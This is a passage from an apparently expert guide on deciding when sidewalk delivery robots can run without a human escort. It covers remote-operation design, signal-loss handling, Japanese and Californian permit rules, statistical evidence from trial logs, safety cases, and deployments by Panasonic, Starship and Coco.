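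The display can help with some of this. In a trial that Colley and colleagues describe, people overseeing ten automated trucks wanted an all-round view and were unsure when the truck could take over again. Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer recommend putting the camera image and map on one screen and drawing the vehicle's future track on the image. New requests should also appear in the main picture, because Colley and colleagues found through eye-tracking that participants hardly looked at the list where requests arrived. The screen can show less while the robot drives itself. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a reduced layout for those stretches, but its 36 participants only clicked through an online prototype, so the design is worth trying but unproven.

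### When the signal drops

A robot that loses its signal can stop on a wide sidewalk, where people will walk around it, but in a crossing it should reach the far side first. Engineers disagree about whether larger vehicles with a similar problem should halt in a line of traffic, as Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) note in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*.

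Panasonic's slides show the robot driving itself to a safe zone after losing its connection, and a Panasonic product sheet describes this as a motion control feature. Neither document gives a success rate. In December 2022, Panasonic's robots ran without an escort in most of Marunouchi, a Tokyo business district, but still had one at crossings with traffic lights.

To be able to finish a crossing alone, the robot should have a fresh connection, a stored path to a stopping point on the far side, and enough green time for the whole distance before it leaves the curb. Driving slowly helps the operator but keeps the robot in the road longer. Crossing a 20-metre road takes 18 seconds at 4 km/h and 12 seconds at 6 km/h. If the link drops, the robot continues along the stored path and uses its own sensors to brake for people and cars. It should stop beyond the curb ramp, because wheelchair users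 need the ramp. A robot without driving software can't do this, so it should have two connections from different phone companies, and it still needs somebody at the crossing.

A slow connection is harder to handle than a lost one. If the operator approves a crossing on green and the message arrives six seconds late, the robot may set off as the light changes. Every command should carry a time stamp, and the robot should ignore any that are too old.

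The company also has to choose the delay limit at which the robot stops. The robot can time messages going to the operator and back, but it can't easily time its own camera or motors. In Luxembourg, these added a fixed delay of about 475 milliseconds. If a company with the same equipment wants to keep the total delay under 700 milliseconds, the robot has to react when the network's round trip exceeds about 225 milliseconds. A limit close to the normal network delay causes constant stops, so a sensible design slows the robot first and stops it only if the delay continues.

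The escort can test all this with a switch that cuts the robot's data connection. The escort should make the first cuts in a yard, the next on a wide sidewalk, and the last on a quiet crossing early in the green phase, where the escort should stay on the side traffic comes from. The operator shouldn't know when a cut is coming.

### The people who replace the escort's hands

Wolf, Krauss and colleagues assign street work to a *field operator*, who drives a vehicle by hand on site until its software can take over again, or removes it if it is defective. The Kagoshima police set no response time for staff called to an emergency, so the company must set its own for each part of the route.

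If the control room needs one minute to notice a problem and call, and the field operator needs two minutes to set off and then cycles at an average of 15 km/h, help reaches a robot 1 kilometre away after seven minutes. The Coco 1 had a delivery radius of 5 kilometres, where help would take 23 minutes. A larger area therefore needs several standby points, or field staff who move around with the robots. Somebody has to wait on site at crossings that the robot can't reliably finish alone.

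Moving a disabled robot takes preparation. If a passer-by tries to help by pressing an emergency stop like the one on the Hamburg robot, this also locks the wheels. The field team needs a low trolley, a brake release that works with a flat battery and, for the heavier robots, a second person. The escort can time a practice recovery on the route's worst paving.

Police officers and firefighters need a telephone number in large type on both ends of the robot, next to a number that identifies it. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues assign these calls to a fleet manager, while a remote operator moves the vehicle if necessary. Firefighters should already know how to release the brakes, because they may need to clear the robot from a doorway or a hose line. Half an hour with the robot at the local station would be enough to teach them.

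After an accident, the Kagoshima police require the company to halt the trial for the robot involved and for any others that might share the fault. If the system caused the accident, the company has to find the cause and agree on preventive measures with the police. In that case, robots that drive autonomously or out of sight also need another road check before they restart. The control room therefore needs a way to stop every similar robot at once, and a staged emergency is a good time to test it.

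In the last rehearsals, the escort can wait around the corner while the company disables a robot on a wide stretch of sidewalk. The operator then has to notice the fault, speak to passers-by and call the field team, which moves the robot. The escort times the response and steps in if anyone can't get past.

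## Deciding when the escort can leave

Staged emergencies show that an operator and a field team can handle problems they have practised. A company also needs to know how often problems occur on an ordinary day before it takes the escort off the street. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the operating domain.
2. Write down which results will let the escort leave.
3. Run the robot with the escort and count events.
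4. Test situations that rarely come up by themselves, such as a lost signal.
5. Decide separately for each part of the route.
6. Record who signed and when the decision expires.

The second step has to come before the third because someone who has already read the log can usually find a reason not to count its worst entry.

### Fixing the domain

An operating domain should be specific enough that anyone can check whether a trip fell inside it. "Downtown, in the daytime" is too vague. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, an earlier version of the state's rules for automated vehicles, lists area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. For a sidewalk robot, the company should add the crossings, the narrowest sidewalk and the level of crowding. A usable domain might be "these 4 kilometres of sidewalk and these eleven crossings, 9:00 to 17:00, April to October, no heavy rain".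 Hours outside the domain don't count toward the decision to remove the escort.

The maker may already have set a narrower domain in the manual. A National Police Agency official said at the April 2026 working group that this was the main problem in one of the Aichi trials of walking robots. The robot's manual assumed that it would work in restricted areas, with nobody around while it moved by itself. The police had no other way to confirm its safety at the time, which is why the trial used the cones.

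### Japan's 240 hours

In Japan, a small robot must complete at least 240 hours of closely escorted trials before any other kind of trial on public roads. In these trials, classed as category 8, a person stays within about 1 to 2 metres and can stop the robot at once. According to the Kagoshima circular, the rule applies to three legal classes: small ride-on devices, motorised wheelchairs and remotely operated small vehicles, which include delivery robots. The hours can come from another robot of the same size, equipment and performance. They must be run in surroundings that match or resemble those of the planned trial and, in principle, on public roads.

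The 240 hours include loading, adjustments, maintenance and short waits between runs, but the robot must be driving for at least half of them. That is a minimum of 120 driving hours, or 480 kilometres at 4 km/h. A robot out for eight hours a day reaches 240 hours in six working weeks.

A company can skip the running hours if documents allow the police to confirm the robot's safety and performance objectively. Under the circular, the papers that accompany a notification qualify, so a certificate from the Robot Delivery Association can replace six weeks on the street. The certificate isn't really equivalent, though, because it covers the machine, while the hours also test it on streets like the ones it will use, so a cautious company would still do some of the running.

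Whichever option the company chooses, it must first run the robot at a test site under the conditions it expects on the street. The criteria specify how long the robot must run but not how many failures are allowed. A company could finish its 240 hours with a dozen near-collisions, and the police would have to judge whether it had demonstrated safety.

The next step is the *police road check*, in which an officer or police employee who knows traffic law watches the robot on the route. Permits for autonomous travel, or for manual driving from out of sight, require this check first. Manual driving within sight doesn't need it, according to the National Police Agency's 2026 slides. The observer considers the points described earlier and how many robots each operator is running. After consulting the prefecture's traffic regulation division, the station chief can waive all or part of the check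 if there is good reason to think safety won't suffer.

A road check can catch obvious faults, but it is too short to reliably catch occasional ones. If a robot mishandles one crossing in 50 and the route has ten crossings, it has an 82 percent chance of completing a single pass without an error.

Japan requires an escort for robots driven from out of sight unless a stopped robot would always be safe. Planners can apply the same test to robots that drive themselves by checking, every few metres along the route, whether the robot would endanger or block anyone if it stood there until the field team arrived. On many routes, only the crossings and a few narrow spots fail this test, so the company can post people there instead of sending an escort along the whole route.

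### The simpler route of 2021

Japan once had a different 240-hour rule that is easy to confuse with the present one. The National Police Agency's *特定自動配送ロボット等の公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可基準* (2021) offered a simpler procedure for robots that met what are now the length, width and speed limits for small robots. To qualify, the company had to have already run the robot, or one of the same type, under remote supervision for 240 hours in the same or similar surroundings. Again, half of that time had to be spent driving. A robot in the motorised wheelchair class needed a further 240 hours with a person close by, for a total of at least 480 hours.

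In return, the police reviewed only documents, without a check on the road. They also counted operation in other prefectures and normally gave permits for up to a year instead of six months, according to the economy ministry's outline of the scheme. A newcomer without the hours could qualify by hiring an experienced company to operate its robots, or by having one train its operators and stand by to help.

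The 2021 criteria define "similar surroundings" more fully than the current ones. The police considered traffic, road width, signals and crosswalks, and whether the robot ran by day or night. The applicant submitted the total hours and distance, a route map and photographs of the main roads, and the station chief decided together with the prefectural police and the national agency. The agency abolished this procedure when it introduced the 2023 criteria, according to the economy ministry's summary, but the police's list of factors is still useful for comparing two districts.

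Robots that travel on the road need different documents. Japan has separate criteria for road tests of automated vehicles, which the National Police Agency revised in 2024, according to the Hiroshima police's *自動運転等の公道実証実験に係る道路使用許可の取扱いの改正について* (2024).

### What would have happened otherwise?

A company that wants to go further than the Japanese criteria and set a pass mark must first decide which interventions to count. The interventions in an escort's log differ mainly in what would have happened if the escort had done nothing. The table shows an invented log of 120 interventions in 120 driving hours.

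| Type | Example | Without the escort | Number in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Stops a robot that has not reacted to a child | Probably a collision | 2 |
| Unclear | Stops a robot, and the recording doesn't settle whether it would have braked | Unknown | 7 |
| Precautionary | Stops a robot that had already begun to brake | Probably nothing | 27 |
| Rescue | Pushes the robot off a broken slab | The robot stands there until someone comes | 24 |
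| Routine help | Presses the crossing button | The robot waits for a stranger | 60 |

The intervention rate depends on which rows the company counts.

| Counting rule | Interventions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the escort did | 120 | One per hour |
| Rescues and routine help | 84 | One per 1.4 hours |
| Preventive and unclear | 9 | One per 13 hours |
| Preventive only | 2 | One per 60 hours |

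The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, yet each accurately describes the same log. If the company publishes "one intervention in 60 hours" and a competitor counts everything, nobody can compare the two robots. A company should publish its counting rule with the rate.

For safety decisions, the preventive and unclear stops belong together. Without the unclear ones, a company with a broken camera would look safer because it would have fewer proven failures. The number of field staff the company needs depends on rescues and routine help. At one rescue in five hours, ten robots would together need two rescues an hour. The 60 button presses may need a different solution, such as a route with no push-button crossings.

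Sorting the stops is hard because the recording can't show what would have happened if the escort hadn't acted. A reviewer can see whether the software had already ordered the brakes to engage, but can only guess whether the braking would have been enough or whether the pedestrian would have stepped aside. One remedy is to have two people classify each stop separately, without knowing which result the company hopes for, and to put every disagreement in the unclear row. Restaging the most worrying cases on a closed site with a dummy also helps.

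Some failures involve no intervention. The 2021 criteria gave three examples of events that a company had to report to the police even without a crash: crossing against a red light, stopping in a junction because of a fault and blocking vehicles, and making a pedestrian stop suddenly. An escort must log such an event even when it is too late to intervene.

Regulators of road vehicles have also moved toward measures that depend less on how nervous the supervisor is. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' April 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new things companies must report.

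### Hours, kilometres or crossings

Changing the unit of exposure can reverse a comparison. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated a Segway delivery robot on a map of city sidewalks and ran 100 deliveries with each of seven kinds of navigation software. They recorded a "physical assistance" event when a collision tipped the robot over or battered it so badly that a person would have had to recover it. These events ended 9 to 36 percent of runs, depending on the software.

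Software called GNM had 6.9 recovery events per kilometre, compared with 2.6 for Nav2 with satellite positioning, a more conventional system. GNM looks safer per run, with 16 runs needing recovery against 22, and per hour, with 4.4 events against 11. But it moved at only 0.19 metres per second, ran out of time in 84 percent of its runs, and covered 2.3 kilometres in total, compared with 8.6 for Nav2.

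These events were simulated with academic software, so the rates are weak evidence about a commercial robot. But a company that measures events only per hour can meet its criterion by letting its robot move slowly or wait at the curb. It should set one criterion per kilometre or per crossing, and another for the share of deliveries the robot completes on time.

### What a log without events proves

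Suppose the robot causes no serious event in T driving hours of an escorted trial. If events occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none is e^(−rT). Setting that probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result. Then rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/T, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound.

Completing Japan's minimum of 120 driving hours without an event shows only that the true rate is probably below 3/120, or one event per 40 hours. To show a rate below one per 10,000 hours, the company needs 30,000 hours without an event. One robot driving five hours a day, 250 days a year, would take 24 years. Twenty robots, each with an escort, would take about 14 months.

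The table gives the chance that a robot gets through 120 hours without an event, depending on how safe it really is.

| True rate | Chance of a clean 120 hours |
|---|---|
| One event per 20 hours | 0.2% |
| One per 40 hours | 5% |
| One per 100 hours | 30% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 89% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 99% |

Operators can use a clean log to rule out a terrible robot, but hardly to distinguish a mediocre robot from an excellent one, since both will usually have clean logs.

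The same formula works for crossings. At four crossings an hour, 120 hours give 480 crossings, and a record with no bad crossings shows a rate below one in 160. A service that makes 100 crossings a day could still have a bad one about every day and a half.

Restarting the clock after each event weakens the test by giving the robot repeated chances to pass. A robot with a true rate of one event per 100 hours has a 30 percent chance of passing any given 120-hour trial, and about a two in three chance of passing at least one of three. The company should count all the hours and extend the trial. With one event it needs 190 hours in total to reach the same bound of one event per 40 hours, and with two events it needs 252. Allowing these extensions raises the chance of passing a robot whose true rate is one event per 40 hours from 5 percent to about 9 percent, which is acceptable if the company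 decided on the extensions in advance.

### Harms a short trial can and cannot measure

| Harm | Can a trial of a few hundred hours measure it? |
|---|---|
| Halts that block the sidewalk | Yes |
| People who have to stop or step aside | Yes, if the escort logs them |
| Stalls in crossings | Partly, with enough crossings |
| Failure to react to a person | Only if it is fairly common |
| A fall that breaks an old person's hip | No |
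| A car hitting the stalled robot or swerving into someone | No |
| Theft, opened lids and pranks | Poorly, because the escort deters them |
| People who avoid the street because of the robots | No, because they never appear in the log |

A trial behind barriers measures even less. Researchers and a supplier told the April 2026 working group that such trials cannot show how a robot copes with people close by. Waragai Yoshitomo (藁谷嘉知) of Tohoku Enterprise, which supplies Boston Dynamics' walking robots in Japan, said they leave out how people pass close to a robot, how it responds to unexpected movements, and situations with several people and obstacles at once. He has an interest in making this point because he wants the police to allow more trials without barriers, but he is correct.

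### Does a slow, light robot need less evidence?

Few companies can afford 30,000 escorted hours, and many engineers would say a sidewalk robot doesn't need them. It hits with about as much energy as a brisk walker, so collisions should rarely cause severe injuries. In their view, a company can base early decisions on minor events, which happen often enough to measure in a short trial, along with tests of the stop function and a written safety argument.

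Tests of the stop function are the strongest part of this reply because they are quick. The 3/T formula also works for repeated tests, so 300 stops without a failure, which take five hours at one a minute, show a failure rate below one in 100. The company can then combine this rate with the log. If the robot needs a preventive stop once in 60 hours, as in the example above, and fewer than one in 100 stops fail, a needed stop will fail less than once in 6,000 hours. Showing that by direct observation would take 18,000 hours without a failed stop.

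Two preventive stops in 120 hours are also compatible with a true rate of one every 19 hours, which would reduce the combined figure to one every 1,900 hours. The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent, but a crowded street might both confuse the robot's sensors and slow the connection that carries the stop command, because of all the phones there. The company should therefore run many of its stop tests in the places where the escort has had to step in. It should also vary the slope, load, battery level and paving, because 300 stops on the same dry slab don't show how well the robot stops in other conditions.

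The claim about kinetic energy is weaker, since several of the worst outcomes don't depend on the robot's energy. An old person can fall over a stationary robot, a wheelchair user can roll into traffic to get around one, and in a crash at a crossing the energy comes from the car.

There is also little evidence about injuries. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the speed of each simulated impact, using vehicle crash data and a correction for the robot's lower weight. Pedestrian injury was the largest running cost they modelled, at about $9 to $30 per run. These estimates seem to contradict the engineers' reply, but they may be too high. One program that barely moved, and ran out of time in 91 percent of its runs, still had a cost of $9.30, and data from car crashes may exaggerate the harm from a bump at walking pace. The result is mainly a reason to collect real injury data.

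Minor events help predict severe ones only where one leads to the other, as when a robot stalls in a crossing and is then hit by a car. Suppose a robot stalls in one crossing out of 500, the operator fails to clear it before the lights change in one stall out of five, and a driver then fails to avoid it one time in 100. The robot would be hit once in 250,000 crossings, or about every seven years at 100 crossings a day. The first two rates can be estimated in a trial, but the third is a guess. If it is one in ten instead, the robot would be hit about every eight months.

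The reply is mostly sound for sidewalk robots away from crossings, provided the company also measures how much sidewalk the robot blocks. At crossings, the company should either keep a person there or gather much more evidence. The reply doesn't work for road-going robots, which are faster and heavier.

A set of early criteria for a sidewalk robot could look like this. The thresholds are examples rather than a published standard.

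| Measure | Pass | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive and unclear stops | At most one in 190 driving hours | Fewer than one per 40 hours |
| Stalls in crossings | None in 600 crossings | Fewer than one in 200 |
| Remote stop | No failure in 300 varied tests | Fails less than once in 100 |
| Arrival of the field team | On time in all of 20 unannounced drills | Late less than about once in seven |

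The robot in the example log had nine preventive and unclear stops in 120 hours, so it would fail the first criterion by a wide margin and still need its escort.

### Writing the safety case

A *safety case* is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The main claim might be that the robot can run on a named route by day without an escort. The author breaks this into smaller claims until a test or a log can support each one.

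| Claim | Evidence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes for people by itself | Escort's log, reviewed stops, tests with dummies | New software or sensors, snow, darkness |
| The operator can stop the robot | Stop tests on the route at the busiest hour | New control-room equipment, another phone network |
| A stopped robot endangers nobody | Route survey with measured widths, halts by place | Roadworks, café tables, snow piles |
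| Someone arrives in time | Timed recoveries | A larger area, fewer field staff |

The last column is the most useful because it shows the company when to look at the evidence again. The author should also list the assumptions in the document, such as the one-in-100 guess about drivers, and say what happens to the conclusion if a guess is wrong by a factor of ten.

A company can write a persuasive safety case for almost anything, so a safety case is weak evidence until a qualified outsider has tried to find flaws in it. In the United States, for example, NHTSA spent nearly a decade encouraging makers of automated vehicles to submit voluntary safety assessments, which the agency neither approves nor comments on. The law firm Covington & Burling reports in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that companies tended to send general descriptions of their products.

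### California's mileage rules

California no longer leaves the safety case to the company's discretion. Under its rules of 28 April 2026, a company needs a safety case covering at least 14 areas to get a permit, and the DMV evaluates it, with outside technical help if it wants. The DMV rejected some commenters' objection that the requirement goes beyond the industry's definitions of a safety case, such as the one in the standard UL 4600.

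The rules also require a manufacturer to test first with a safety driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for those over 10,000 pounds. Heavy vehicles must complete at least 200,000 of their one million total miles in California, but can complete the rest elsewhere.

These rules cover motor vehicles on public roads, so they mainly concern road-going robots. Covington notes that low-speed vehicles, a class that included Nuro's R2, have a separate minimum. Nobody can sit in a seatless robot for the first stage, so Nuro used converted cars. A company planning to do the same should first ask the DMV whether miles in a different vehicle count.

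At an average of 25 mph, driving 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours, about 17 times the Japanese minimum of 120 hours. Covering that distance without a serious event shows a rate below roughly one per 16,700 miles. This is a much tighter bound than 120 hours can give, but a vehicle at that speed can kill someone, and 50,000 miles is too short a distance to show that such deaths will be rare.

Reaching the minimum mileage doesn't entitle a company to a permit. For commercial service, the DMV must find that the company has tested enough to show no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The DMV can also restrict the number of vehicles, the area, the speed or the weather without withdrawing a permit. A company can use similar limits when deciding where and when a robot needs an escort. If the robot passes in all conditions except darkness, the escort can leave during the day.

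Both California and Japan set a minimum amount of exposure and let an official decide what counts as passing. California's rules may still change, because the Teamsters union in the state has promised to challenge them in court and some politicians want to overturn them.

### When old evidence stops counting

Evidence becomes less useful when the robot or its surroundings change. New software is the most frequent change and the easiest to overlook. Japan's definition of a robot of the same type covers size, equipment and performance but doesn't mention software. However, a permit forbids the company to use any robot or related system other than the one in its application, so the company should ask the police whether a software update counts as a different system.

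After an update to the perception software, the company can still rely on its tests of the emergency button, but no longer on its record of how the robot reacted to people. It can replay its old sensor recordings through the new version and look for cases where the robot would now brake later. After that it needs new hours with an escort. One robot driving 25 hours a week takes almost five weeks to reach 120 hours, so a company that updates its software every week will never finish. It can freeze the software during the trial, or it can finish in a week by spreading the hours over five identical robots. The shorter trial would cover only one week's weather and street works.

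The company needs to compare a new district with the old one, using the 2021 list of traffic, width, signals, crosswalks and time of day. Evidence about braking on wide sidewalks probably carries over if the new sidewalks are equally wide. If the new route includes the company's first crossing without signals, the hours it has already collected provide no evidence about such crossings. An escort can return for that crossing alone.

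Winter affects several claims at once. If ice cuts the robot's braking from 3.5 to 1 metre per second squared, its braking distance at 6 km/h grows from 0.4 to 1.4 metres. Snow also narrows the sidewalk, buries the curb ramps where the robot should stop, and slows the field team. By December, evening deliveries that were in daylight in September are in the dark. A company that gathered its evidence from April to October should treat the first snow like a move to a new district.

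California turns some of these judgements into rules. A manufacturer needs a modified permit after any of seven kinds of change, including a different level of automation or different days of operation, and each triggers further mileage, safety-case and document requirements. Adding Sundays matters because a shopping street has different people on it that day.

### Who signs

The person who signs off on removing the escort should be able to postpone the launch and should not have a delivery target to meet. If that is hard to arrange, as it may be in a small company, an outside engineer or the robot's insurer could review the file instead. The escorts should also say in writing, without their manager present, whether they would let the robot travel this route alone tomorrow. They have watched it for longer than anyone else, although they know that saying yes may end their job.

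The signed record should include:

- the operating domain, with the map
- the robot's hardware and software versions
- the criteria, with the date on which the company fixed them
- the full log, the counting rule and the result for each criterion
- any criterion that the company waived, and why
- the objections of anyone who disagreed
- the name of the person responsible for each robot from the first day without an escort
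- the expiry date and the changes that end the decision earlier

A first decision to withdraw the escort can reasonably stand for six months, since Japanese trial permits normally last no longer. The company then reviews the remote operators' log against the same criteria and either renews the decision or sends the escort back out.

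## How deployments in Fujisawa, Stockholm and Los Angeles reached remote supervision

Panasonic in Fujisawa, Starship in Stockholm and Coco in Los Angeles all run sidewalk robots with no employee walking beside them, but they reached that point in different ways. Panasonic began with an escort next to every robot and withdrew the escorts over 17 months. Starship already had years of experience in other cities when it received a permit to run robots unaccompanied in Stockholm. Coco used remote drivers from the first trip and later automated some of the driving.

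### Fujisawa

Panasonic first put a delivery robot on the street in November 2020 in Fujisawa Sustainable Smart Town, a 19-hectare development with just over 2,000 residents on the site of a former Panasonic factory. The company already had some practice at remote supervision from running self-driving cars between its headquarters buildings since August 2019. It turned to parcels when the pandemic kept its passengers at home. The dates below come from a 2023 account by NEDO, the agency that helped fund the project, and the escort distances come from Panasonic's slides of February 2023.

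| Date | Robots per operator | Escort's distance | Staff per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 1 | Within 5 m | 2 |
| February 2021 | 2 | Within 5 m | 1.5 |
| June 2021 | 3 | Within 5 m | 1.33 |
| August 2021 | 4 | 10 m or more | 1.25 |
| April 2022 | 4 | No escort | 0.25 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes each robot kept its own escort until April 2022. It excludes field and maintenance staff.

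Panasonic increased the number of robots per operator before removing the escorts, whereas companies usually remove the escorts first. The early increases saved little money, since going from one robot per operator to four cut staffing by less than one person per robot, while removing the escorts cut it by a full person. But they let Panasonic learn with little risk, because an escort could step in if the operator overlooked one robot while helping another.

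Panasonic called the stage that began in August 2021 a simulation of running without escorts. An escort that far back can do little to prevent an accident, so for eight months the robots and the operator dealt with traffic largely by themselves. Panasonic added the fourth robot in the same month that it moved the escorts back, so if interventions had risen, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible. Making the changes a few weeks apart would have avoided this problem.

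Little has been published to justify removing the escorts. According to Panasonic's slides, the permit fell under the 2021 police criteria described earlier, which include 240 hours of prior running. Higashijima Katsuyoshi, who led the project, told NEDO that nobody had defined what would count as safe. Panasonic and the ministries worked out the requirements together, and the company then built them into the system.

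Some of the robot's behaviors probably helped. It can finish a crossing after losing its connection. It also stops when someone walks toward it, even if they wouldn't collide, and plays a message inviting the person to go first. Panasonic also fitted a safety unit certified to IEC 62061, an international standard for safety-related machine controls.

According to Panasonic's slides, parts of the operation remained in category 4, with both a distant operator and an escort. In Marunouchi, where the robots sold drinks and capsule toys from December 2022 to February 2023, the remote operator called a waiting staff member to accompany the robot over two crossings.

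The Marunouchi trial produced the most detailed results that Panasonic has published:

- The robots ran on all 40 planned days and made about 20 sales a day.
- They touched nobody and hit nothing.
- More than 20 people gathered around a robot in about 8,000 "scenes" in December and 1,000 in the new year.
- The robots made about 50 crossings, and the escort never had to intervene. The remote operator did take over when a taxi stopped to let passengers in or out.

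Fifty crossings without an escort intervening show only that the true intervention rate is probably below one in 17 crossings. Panasonic also didn't define a "scene". At more than 300 a day in December, each must have been short, so the total is a poor measure of how many separate crowds the robots met.

In July 2023 Panasonic became the first company to run delivery robots under Japan's new notification procedure. It then resumed increasing the number of robots per operator. According to Panasonic (2025), it received approval on 23 January 2025 for one operator to supervise ten robots, five in Fujisawa, two in Kadoma near Osaka and three in Saga, on the island of Kyushu. The company said that AI software took over some of the operator's tasks and greatly reduced the workload, but it gave no measurements. A Panasonic product sheet dates the trial to January and February 2025 and still lists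 the system's capacity as four robots per operator. The ten-robot trial was therefore a demonstration, and the company hasn't published how long all ten ran at once or how often two needed help at the same time. It also hasn't explained who would go to a stalled robot in Saga.

#### Escorts return for a faster robot

In January 2026 Panasonic put staff back on the street in Fujisawa. Its May 2026 report to a government council describes a new robot that drives at 9 km/h on the left edge of the roadway and at 6 km/h or less on the sidewalk. Fully loaded, the robot weighs 200 kilograms and has about 625 joules of kinetic energy at top speed, compared with 74 for the 120-kilogram Marunouchi robot at 4 km/h.

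Panasonic posted four escorts along the route, one of whom moved between two stretches. They told the remote operator what was around the robot and whether it could proceed, waved cars past it, and carried wireless buttons to stop it on their own judgement. The robot lacked the horn control that the vehicle standards require, and the transport ministry's exemption relied on the escorts to warn people instead. Panasonic will need to fit a horn before it can withdraw them.

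In a very small trial on 29 and 30 January, the robot delivered drinks, rice and bottles over a route of about 500 metres, and three customers answered the survey. The delivery took 8 minutes 34 seconds, half the time Panasonic gives for its slower robot. The average speed was 3.5 km/h, so stops and slow stretches cancelled most of the advantage of the higher top speed. The company lists running without escorts as an unsolved task. It also found that people had more trouble telling what the robot would do next than with any sense of danger.

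Although small robots had run without escorts for almost four years, the new robot still had to start again. That seems right, since it uses a different part of the street, travels faster and has stronger brakes and motors. Panasonic has never published how often escorts had to step in during the eight months when they followed at a distance, which is the figure needed to justify first withdrawing them in 2022.

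### Stockholm

Before its current service, the delivery company foodora tried a robot in Stockholm with the telecoms operator Tele2, according to Reuters' *Doora, bring me a pizza please! Stockholm pilots delivery droid* (2021). The current service began on 13 March 2025, when Starship's robots started carrying groceries from a foodora store in the Södermalm district. In June, Starship announced a second area, Solna, in *foodora and Starship expand robot delivery service in Stockholm* (2025).

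The fleet started with 15 robots, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Starship Technologies agrees tie up with Swedish firm foodora*. A year later, the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute (VTI, 2026) also counted 15 in the project it was studying, five of them in the City of Stockholm.

*Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes Starship's Stockholm fleet as the first in Sweden to run unaccompanied. Earlier Swedish trials, such as those of self-driving shuttle buses, kept a safety operator on board. No public account describes an escorted stage in Stockholm, though Starship's staff may well have walked with the robots while they learned the streets.

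The Swedish Transport Agency granted the trial permit after Starship showed what its robots could do safely, how it would operate them and how it would manage the risks. The agency's general guidance, *Kompletterande upplysningar för ansökan om tillstånd för försöksverksamhet med automatiserade fordon* (Transportstyrelsen, 2023), mentions two inspections. In one, officials examine the system at the applicant's premises. In the other, they watch the vehicle drive at the trial site, much as Japanese police do in their road check. Neither Starship nor the agency appears to have published the application or the results.

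Starship's main argument was probably its record elsewhere. At the launch, Starship Technologies (2025) claimed 15 million kilometres travelled, 7 million deliveries and 150,000 safe road crossings a day. Three months later the company gave a figure of 125,000 crossings a day, including driveways. The company didn't explain the difference, which is a reason to treat both crossing figures as rough.

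A fleet of 15 robots could give Stockholm its own safety record within weeks, if somebody counted the bad crossings and published the count. As a rough estimate, if 2,000 robots make 125,000 crossings a day, 15 average robots make about 940. After a month without a bad crossing, Starship could show a rate below one in 9,000 for these streets, instead of relying on evidence from elsewhere.

Remote staff took over the escort's job. According to Starship, the robots drive themselves most of the time, and people monitor them and can assist at any moment. The company calls this Level 4 autonomy, which means the software can drive under set conditions without needing a person to take over. Starship hasn't said how many robots each person monitors in Stockholm, where those people work, or how long a colleague needs to reach a stranded robot.

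#### What the researchers saw

Linköping University is leading a study of the fleet from May 2025 to May 2027. According to Drive Sweden, the partners include VTI, Starship, the City of Stockholm and the Transport Agency. The innovation agency Vinnova puts its funding at about 1.4 million kronor in *When delivery robots enter public spaces*. The researchers follow robots through the streets, film what happens and interview people. They then watch the clips with the other partners in workshops, and the whole group once followed a delivery together.

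Early impressions were good. VTI reported that the city had received hardly any complaints and that many people found the robots cute. The only reported problem was some congestion outside the Södermalm warehouse, where the robots park. VTI's Daniel Rudmark called people "surprisingly positive and helpful", but noted that the sidewalks were crowded before the robots arrived.

Five robots in a large city would draw few complaints even if each were fairly annoying, and a person who has to step into the road to get around one may not know whom to tell. Rudmark's word "helpful" should also concern planners, because strangers may be doing some of an escort's work for free, as they did in the TikTok clips.

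The team's first paper sets out a research design and problems raised in workshops, so it can't establish that the robots are safe. Several of these problems are still relevant to supervision. Seasonal sales of Christmas trees changed the robots' routes, a local detail an escort would notice at once. The project partners were unsure who is liable when a robot runs into illegally placed building materials. Swedish law puts the robots in the same class as motorbikes, so using that class to keep them off the city's narrowest streets would ban motorbikes there too. In Japan, a police station can write such a limit into a permit.

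Pelikan and colleagues acknowledge that Starship depends on a regulator that takes part in the same workshops, which may make the company careful about what it admits there. An advantage is that the officials who will decide on the next permit have watched the robots on film and on the street. There is still no public count of remote interventions, halts in crossings or rescues.

### Los Angeles

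Coco launched in the Los Angeles area in 2020, during the lockdowns, according to *Zach Rash*, HumanX's page on Coco's co-founder and chief executive. A person drove every trip remotely. New Atlas described the later Coco 1 as "entirely remotely controlled".

Smith (2023) interviewed Rash for *The Human-Operated Sidewalk Robots (With Added Smiles)* when this was still the normal arrangement. Many of the first drivers were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played video games. Each driver trained for more than 30 hours before making a first delivery and learned to give way to everyone on the sidewalk, including pets. Rash said waiting for full self-driving was unnecessary. He expected partial autonomy to let one driver control several robots and step in only at difficult moments.

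In *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery*, Buntz (2025) wrote that by April 2025 the robots handled basic navigation themselves, while remote staff took control at busy intersections, construction sites and awkward drop-offs. In an undated interview with Asplund, *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, Rash said that Coco had wanted to be good at running a delivery service first and to add autonomy over time. He also said that Coco moves its operators between orders and even between countries to keep them busy. He expected that supervising ten robots at once would become possible as the software improved.

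In February 2026, Coco Robotics (2026) presented a new model, Coco 2, as a shift "from human-guided robotics to full autonomy". Jones (2026) reported in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* that the robot operates fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers. Two days later, Rash said in the Los Angeles Times' *A new delivery bot is coming to L.A.* (2026) that people would still oversee the robots in case they ran into trouble, such as a damaged sidewalk or unexpected construction.

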